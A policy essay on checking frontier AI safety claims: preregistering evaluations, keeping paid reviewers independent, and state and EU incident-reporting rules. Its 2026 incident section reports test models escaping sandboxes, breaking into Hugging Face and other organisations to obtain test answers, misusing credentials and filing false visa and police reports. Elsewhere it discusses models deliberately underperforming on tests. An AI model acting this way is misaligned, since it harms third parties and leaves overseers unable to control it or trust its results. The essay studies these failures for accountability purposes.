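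The only documented uses of PREP-Eval so far are demonstrations by its creators, who applied it to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. The companion page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists the examples, which include a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods, tests of a customer service agent, and a choice between two face recognition systems. These demonstrations show that the steps can fit different kinds of test, but they can't show whether registration changes what people report, because the researchers in the existing studies had already finished.

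#### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro designed her template for behavioral experiments, in which researchers study AI agents much as psychologists study people. It would also suit many safety tests, such as those that check whether a model deceives its users.

Researchers record the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the number of retries and what they will do when the model refuses to answer. If another AI model grades the answers, they specify that model and its instructions too. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they list them all and promise to report every result.

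The template's most useful addition for AI is a section on pilot testing. Researchers must disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped their hypothesis. Someone who tried 15 prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should trust the result less than if it had come from the first prompt.

Some economists have questioned whether preregistration is worth the trouble when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it more necessary. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions of a study a psychologist can try, but an AI researcher can try hundreds in an afternoon. The worked example supports her, since the chance of a misleading score rises quickly with each extra run. Others argue that publishing the code is enough, because anyone can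 then rerun the experiment. A rerun would confirm the reported result but wouldn't reveal the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

#### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Drafts drew comments from 23 outside experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups. A reader gives a report one point for each item it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

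STREAM applies to the finished report, so it can't force a developer to plan ahead, but several of its items would expose selective reporting. Under STREAM, developers should state how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is. They should say which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before or after running the test. They should also say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance.

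In the worked example, a developer that reported the lowest of five runs would have to disclose the other four or leave their results visibly missing. A similar rule for influence-campaign tests would have required Anthropic to disclose when it decided that its test of Mythos 5.1 could not settle the question.

McCaslin and colleagues tried the checklist on several published model reports and had five people score two of them to see whether the scores agreed. They warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe, because a developer can describe a poor test clearly.

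*Evaluation Cards* (2026) contains a similar checklist that starts one stage earlier, with whether the test's author publicly registered its design before building it. This matters because the author can also leave out tasks on which a model does too well.

#### Proposed registries

In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Samuel Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov". Organizations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. High-risk systems would also have to meet set thresholds before deployment, which makes the plan closer to pre-release approval than to the medical registry it is named after. Hill's one-page proposal leaves open who would run the registry and what a developer would have to commit to before testing.

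McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, described a national registry in much more detail. Developers would file information about each frontier model before deploying it, including how they tested it and what they found, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments would keep the contents confidential, fine developers that didn't comply and require businesses to check that any frontier model they used was registered. The registry would collect test results but not advance plans, so officials would be unlikely to notice if a developer dropped a test. Adding a plan to each entry would fix that with little extra work.

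| Proposal | What people would file | When | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: PREP-Eval | Goals, methods and analysis plan, then a final report with any changes | Before data collection and after analysis | The public or chosen reviewers |
| Vaccaro: template | Model versions, prompts, settings, hypotheses and pilot history | Before data collection | The public |
| McCaslin and colleagues: STREAM | Details of the test, number of runs and when thresholds were set | With the model report | The public, with a third party checking secret details |
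| McKernon and colleagues: national registry | Facts about the model and its test results | Before deployment, then twice a year | Government |

#### Who already registers AI tests

None of these proposals binds a frontier developer. The best example of regular preregistration comes from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. According to Carro and colleagues, the institute wrote in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. This is the institute's own account, but it suggests that planning ahead, which takes time, can also save it.

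Some academics register their work too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examined how academic papers misrepresent what AI can do, has a registered plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The plan covers how to handle missing values, and the paper lists where the study departed from it. Because the study dealt with published papers, it involved none of the secrecy or deadline pressure that developers face.

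### Where AI testing differs from drug trials

#### Testers need to explore

Red teamers often find the worst problems by following a hunch. If a developer could test only what it had registered, it might miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

Even in medicine, registration allows researchers to run analyses they didn't plan, provided they label the findings as exploratory. Researchers can also register a rule for adapting the test. In Vaccaro's example, if a model gets more than 90% of the questions right in a pilot, the researchers switch to harder questions they had already set aside.

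The medical rule for registering trials needs one change for AI safety. If a red teamer gets a model to produce a working plan for a weapon, the finding is alarming whether or not anyone planned the test. But if an unplanned test finds nothing, the developer may have run many tests and reported only this one. Developers should therefore have to report dangerous findings from unplanned tests in full, and readers should give less weight to unplanned tests that find no problem.

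#### Models change every few weeks

A drug trial can last for years, so a month spent on registration makes little difference, but an AI developer may produce a new model snapshot every week and finish testing it in a few days. Anthropic's reason for no longer specifying its tests in advance was that they changed frequently.

Developers can file a plan without waiting for approval. A developer could register one standing plan for all its models and add a dated amendment whenever it improved a test. Each amendment might take an hour. Carro and colleagues suggest separating the tests developers use to check progress during training from those they save for the finished model. A developer could then experiment freely with the first group but would have to report everything in the second.

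Developers would still need to name the exact model snapshot behind each result. Otherwise, they could register a test of one version, run it on several and report only the version that did worst.

#### A developer could run the test first

An AI developer could test a model in private, see the score and only then file its test plan. This is the most serious weakness in registration for AI, because the time stamp shows only when the developer filed the plan.

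Vaccaro proposes that researchers attest that they have not started collecting data, so anyone who had already started would have to lie outright. Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers comment on the plan. If a reviewer asks for even a small change, the developer can't simply reuse a result it already has.

Two further measures would make cheating harder. A developer could file its plan before it finishes training the model. It would then have no final snapshot to test, though earlier snapshots would still give it a good idea of the outcome. An outside auditor with at least AAL-2 access could also compare the plan with samples of the developer's testing logs. Registration would make the auditor's work easier, because the plan would list the tests to look for.

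#### Some tests have to stay secret

A public plan for a bioweapons test could reveal to an attacker which steps experts consider hardest. It could also spoil the test if the questions ended up in a model's training data.

A developer could avoid both problems by filing a sealed plan with a regulator. In it, the developer might commit to testing the final snapshot on 50 hacking tasks, running the test five times with a fixed time limit, reporting the average, and applying extra safeguards if the average is 25 or more. The regulator would keep the plan confidential and check it against the results. On release day, the developer would publish how many tests it had registered, how many it had reported and what it had changed, along with the regulator's statement that the numbers were right. STREAM already allows a version of this, in which a developer may leave sensitive details out of its public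 report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement.

A developer could handle part of registration without a regulator by publishing a cryptographic hash of its test plan before testing. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing a single letter produces a completely different string. When the developer later revealed the plan, anyone could confirm that it matched the hash. But a developer could publish hashes for ten different plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so someone would still need to track how many it had published.

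The EU's AI Office is the obvious place to start registering tests, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice already give it their safety frameworks and model reports before release. In the United States, the federal testing center has very few staff for this work. Automation might help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that organizations file plans for high-risk AI research with a verification authority, which could screen them automatically and much faster than medical regulators do. The proposal is meant to prevent banned research, not selective reporting, but software could just as easily check whether every registered test has a result.

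#### Models may recognize a test

The latest Claude models sometimes seem to recognize when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave unusually well, or may deliberately do badly if the test measures dangerous abilities. Publishing the test plan in advance could make recognition more likely, since a model with web access might find the plan. Keeping the plan sealed removes that risk, but a model can still recognize a test from its questions.

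Developers could use registration to decide in advance how to handle a model's suspicion that it is being tested. For example, a developer could commit to counting how often the model mentions being tested, and to treating the result as invalid above a certain rate. This would prevent the developer from citing the suspicion only when it disliked the score. However, a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

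In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. One assumption is that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify this for misuse risks, because it can give its testers better access than any attacker will have, such as a version of the model without safeguards. They see no clear way yet to justify it for the risk that the model itself causes harm, since the model might underperform on tests on purpose.

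Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the assumptions behind safety tests, and say that regulators could halt development when a developer can't defend them. If regulators applied that rule strictly today, it could stop most work on frontier models. A milder version would require developers to register each assumption along with the test and report it beside the score. Readers who see a low score would then also learn that it depends on the model having performed as well as it could.

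## Can a reviewer stay independent when the developer pays?

A registered test plan can expose a missing result only if someone outside the company compares the plan with the final report. In most current and proposed arrangements, the developer hires that person.

Suppose a developer pays a firm $1 million a year to review its safety testing, and the firm discovers that the developer ran its biology tests on a weakened copy of the model. If the firm reports this, it keeps this year's fee but may lose next year's contract, and other developers may avoid hiring it. Even without a bribe or threat, the firm's staff can give the developer the benefit of the doubt on one close question after another and believe they are being fair.

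The strength of this pressure depends on four things:

- who selects the reviewer
- who pays it
- who controls what it can see and publish
- who checks its work

Changing only one of them may achieve little. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to see an unreleased model. The best evidence on changing several at once comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

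*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent the readings to the plant and the regulator. The written rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

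Plants could buy a report for as little as $200. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, but plants said they paid about $480 on average. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

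1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

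The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found 19% in that range. A reading slightly under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

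Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the back-checks. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported particle readings just below the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

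Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was over by less than half. Accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a penalty. This matters for AI because the FRONTIER Act has no penalty for a bad assessment.

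### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the parts together, except the accuracy bonus, which came a year later. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks probably helped too. After the colleges checked an auditor's work at one plant under the old system, that auditor's reports on other plants under that system became more accurate.

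Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the new system's effect wasn't simply a result of attracting better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Suppose a lenient report would bring an auditor $1 million of future work and has a one-in-five chance of being back-checked. The auditor would profit from lying unless getting caught would cost more than $5 million, since a fifth of $5 million is $1 million. If a lottery decides who gets the future work, leniency no longer earns that $1 million, and a much smaller penalty is enough to keep the auditor honest. But a lottery without back-checks would leave the auditor free to take a side payment or skip the measurements.

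The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

AI reviewers would be harder to check than pollution auditors. An engineer can measure the same smokestack ten days later with the same equipment, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. A second team could still rerun a sample of the reviewer's tests on the same snapshot of the model, or reread a sample of the same logs. That would expose invented or careless work, but would be less likely to expose a generous judgment about whether the safeguards were good enough.

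### Auditors and rating agencies

Governments regulate financial auditors but leave clients to hire and pay them. Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee.

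In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and it created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. The audited company still pays the auditor, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

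Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed investments that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link inaccurate ratings to commercial pressure:

- Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades.
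- Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, but together they make it hard to blame the bad ratings on ignorance alone. In the first study, the agency employed people who could see the problem. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. This gave an agency less reason to please a client to collect its fee, but the client still chose which agency to hire.

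### How the AI proposals compare

The table compares the main AI proposals with the reformed system in Gujarat. The Anthropic row comes from the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments that it published in June.

| | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who controls access and publication | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, by lottery | A central fund | The auditor reports to the regulator and the plant | Colleges repeat 20% of readings |
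| Invited AI evaluators today | The developer | The developer, donors or a government | Mostly the developer | Nobody does so routinely |
| Compliance audits (Illinois law and FRONTIER Act) | The developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The auditor has a right to necessary information; the developer redacts and publishes the report | No licensing; the report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts |
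| Adequacy assessments (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer hires the reviewer; rules on funding would follow | The reviewer reports to the government and the developer at the same time | The government can revoke a license or order new assessments |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, with random assignment as an option | Possibly a government or a shared industry fund | The reviewer publishes its own review, leaving out confidential details | The government could license or rate reviewers |

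The AI laws and bills all leave the choice of reviewer to the developer, as does the voluntary accord that technology companies signed with President Trump in September.

#### Fees and financial interests

The Illinois legislation and the FRONTIER Act have nearly the same wording on compliance audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

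These rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract. Neither text defines "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer, as Andersen did to Enron. Neither text limits how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, though even Gujarat's old system had such a limit.

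Developers will also have more reason to want a lenient auditor once audits are compulsory. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an Illinois audit report could become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit.

For adequacy assessments, the U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves most of the details to regulators. To get a license, an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of one client. It would also have to report its sources of funding and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Regulators would face a hard decision about whether an organization that earns all its money from AI developers can count as independent of the industry. There may be no IVOs if it can't, but if it can, the requirement may exclude little beyond shareholdings and shared directors. The bill would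 have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on how independent IVOs are and suggest changes.

METR has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute runs on public funds, so neither loses a fee if it criticizes a developer. But METR still relies on developers for access, and a legal right to that access would do more for its independence than another donor would.

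#### Selection and publication

Anthropic's framework comes closest to the Gujarat reform, even though Anthropic is one of the companies that reviewers would examine. Anthropic warns that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests a shared industry fund and waiting periods for people who move between jobs.

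Under another option in the framework, an agency could seek penalties if it found that a developer's evaluator was not independent or qualified enough, or had too little time or access. The penalty could be a fine or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. Developers would then have a reason to choose evaluators that officials trusted.

However, these are mostly suggestions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the draft that Anthropic later took to Congress. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and would have to report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours. The summary doesn't mention random assignment or shared funding.

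Brundage and colleagues propose a milder remedy for shopping around for an auditor, in which every audit would use standard terms. A developer could still pick its auditor but couldn't negotiate a narrower audit or a veto over the report. They also want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, so that a developer isn't audited by its former employees or by people hoping to work there.

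A yearly lottery would work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, because a reviewer may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. A single term of perhaps three years would give an AI reviewer time to learn, and ruling out renewal would remove the incentive to please the developer in order to keep the contract.

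Publication rules also affect a reviewer's independence. In Illinois, a developer can redact the audit report before officials see it. An independent verification organization (IVO) would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings first. Anthropic would let evaluators publish their own reviews and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

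### Taking away a reviewer's license

Under the House bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules on when an IVO must lose its license. The grounds would include losing its independence, departing seriously from the methods in its application, and using methods that technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could keep the license if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act.

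That exception gives reviewers a good reason to report bad news, since a written warning protects them later. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. Regulators could reduce this problem by making reviewers rank their findings.

The threat of losing a license only works if someone discovers the mistake. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could approve weak safeguards for years without consequences. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to a back-check. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any, or say that a different IVO must do the work. Requiring a second team to recheck a random fifth of each IVO's tests would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

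Regulators may also hesitate to revoke a reviewer's license. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. If only two or three organizations can review a frontier model, revoking one license could leave developers with almost nobody to hire.

### Should victims be able to sue the reviewer?

The House bill would shield IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. This would remove most of the legal risk that might otherwise make an IVO careful. Even under the exception, victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until a judge had considered any early request to dismiss the case, although those documents might be the only proof of what the IVO knew.

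The exception doesn't cover property. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of data but hurt nobody, the data's owners couldn't sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger.

Giving reviewers some protection from lawsuits is reasonable. A nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars could not pay the damages from a catastrophe, and it might not find an insurer to cover them. Without any protection, the most careful organizations might stay out of the market, leaving it to firms with little to lose. A reviewer afraid of lawsuits might also refuse to approve anything.

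But the liability shield goes further than this argument requires. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection for auditors, but only for those that follow established best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. Congress could cap the damages a careless IVO would owe and remove the cap for one that lied. A cap would keep the risk insurable, and insurers would have a reason to check an IVO's methods before covering it.

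### Does competition among reviewers help?

If developers choose their reviewers, competition can reward leniency. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. The pressure may be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. An IVO with four developers as clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

Supporters of private verification reply that the government would set the standard. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about an earlier draft of the House bill, likens the assessments to independent crash tests and stresses that officials and outside experts would decide how much risk is acceptable. That would stop reviewers from competing to offer an easier standard, but they could still compete by checking less thoroughly. Gujarat's auditors all applied the same official pollution limits,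 but many didn't take the measurements.

Competition can also reward quality if some clients need a report that others will believe. In related work on the same Gujarat market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. An AI developer might likewise pay extra for a respected reviewer if it wanted to convince an insurer, a government buyer or a court. Having only a few large reviewers might also help, since each would have more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't enough without a regulator. US financial auditing and credit rating were already highly concentrated when they failed.

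Reviewers could instead compete for a place on an approved list and then be assigned to developers by lottery. Gujarat used a similar system, in which any certified auditor could volunteer, more volunteered than were needed, and the researchers assigned them to plants at random. An AI regulator could admit reviewers based on the quality of their methods and past reports, so that stricter reviewers would get more work instead of less. Each specialty would need several capable reviewers, because random assignment is impossible if only one organization can properly test a model for biological weapons risk.

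## Do duties to report incidents bring out bad news?

An outside reviewer may never hear about a failure unless the developer notices it and writes it down. Incident reporting laws require companies to tell the government about certain failures, so that officials can respond and other developers can check whether they have the same problem. But a company that reports a failure may face lawsuits and investigations that a rival with the same failure avoids because it never looked for it.

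Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and lost business, while an undisclosed incident has a 10% chance of coming out anyway. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless getting caught would cost more than $200 million. These figures are invented, but California's actual maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers can encourage disclosure by raising the penalty, making hidden incidents more likely to surface, or reducing the cost of coming forward.

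### What happened in 2026

The victim, Hugging Face, published the first account of the year's best-known incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI said its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected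 it to the test.

Many people wanted to know more about the incident. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who directs the research center CSET, said OpenAI should share far more detail so that others could learn from it. In updates on July 28 and 29, OpenAI said it had found a few other cases in which models used exposed credentials to get into accounts on outside services. It also said it had asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings.

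OpenAI's disclosure had already led its competitor Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest was from April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, the models had internet access even though they had been told they didn't.

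The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and software it had put online ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that it had reached a real company. Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it also said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

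Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. If Anthropic had not searched, these incidents might never have come out. OpenAI's disclosure prompted that search, which is the clearest evidence in this case that reporting helps others learn.

Anthropic later found more incidents. In October, it told the US State Department that a test model had submitted one visa application through a public web form in May and 19 more in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Officials had not processed any of them. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, adds that a model also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, and that Anthropic detected the series of incidents in late September.

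### The investigations

European Commission officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before telling the public. The Commission later sent each company two formal requests for information and received the replies on November 24. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since.

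By early December, the Commission was still assessing those replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The AI Act exempts some research, but these people said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies in October for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC had opened its inquiry before OpenAI's July announcement, so the subpoenas weren't simply a punishment for disclosure. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the agency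 also expected to examine METR. If helping a developer investigate its own failures draws an evaluator into a federal inquiry, other evaluators may be less willing to help.

State officials concentrated on OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states that demanded more transparency about the attack, and California sued the company on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg" and asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

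The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosure through its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. The group called notifying the authorities and repairing the damage a national security duty and said it would not tolerate late reports, but RMF24 notes that it did not specify any penalties. The group's head, Jay Clayton, demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic, and the administration expected compensation for those affected. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, or by around the start of February.

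It is hard to tell how much of this trouble came from being honest. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had published, so staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic volunteered information that its victims didn't have, and by December it faced the FTC's subpoenas and a likely EU investigation, though California had sued only OpenAI. As of KQED's July report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments. The others may have had no such incidents, or they may not have done a search as extensive as the one that covered 141,006 test runs.

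### What companies have to report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior

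The first three require actual harm, and the second is meant for disasters, such as one that kills more than 50 people. Only the fourth could cover a near miss. None of the break-ins at Hugging Face or the three organizations in Anthropic's review is known to have physically hurt anyone.

The text of California's law, as reproduced by AGORA, excludes a test only for the fourth kind of event, and only when the test was designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to bring out hacking. A state lawyer could therefore argue that the escape was reportable, but would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, not just got past its defenses, and that the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

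| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
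| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the financial regulator | The state's emergency agency and its Attorney General |
| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24, told the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30. If the incidents had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 27 and California's 15-day deadline on August 8. But the earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April, a three-month delay that was far longer than the 12 days between the two deadlines.

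The laws do little about that delay, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company knows something. Mondaq points out that California does not define "discover", so a company might argue that it discovered an incident only when its internal investigation ended. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closes this gap by starting the deadline when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. But a developer that never reads its test logs won't have those facts. Requiring monitoring during training and testing, as in the amendment OpenAI requested from California, would help more than a shorter deadline.

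The EU's code of practice covers more kinds of harm. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days, even if nobody is killed or injured. The deadlines for other serious incidents range from two to 15 days.

#### The gap in federal law

No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about its safeguards. But a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no personal data was stolen and investors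 and consumers were not affected.

Senators have proposed requiring reports of dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it does damage. The Super Intelligence Force's October statement is more strongly worded but has no published procedure, so companies can't tell which incidents to report or by when.

#### What the public doesn't see

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. A report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description of it and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of the model. The yearly summaries combine the reports and leave out the companies' names. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might still guess which company an incident involved, so officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail.

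Some secrecy is sensible, but other developers need to know what went wrong. None of the three laws clearly requires officials to tell them. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's public post. A confidential report to California's emergency office might have stayed there until the following January. Officials could solve much of this problem by promptly sending every frontier developer a technical warning that doesn't name the company involved.

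### When a company stays silent

Employees may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. California protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the company has broken the state's AI law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employer also may not make them sign a contract that prevents them from reporting these things.

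This protection covers more than the reporting duty does. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's network, but nobody is hurt. The developer may decide it has nothing to report. A safety researcher who reasonably believes the escape reveals a serious danger can still go to the Attorney General. She could also go if the company had broken a promise in its safety framework to investigate such escapes, because breaking the framework violates the law.

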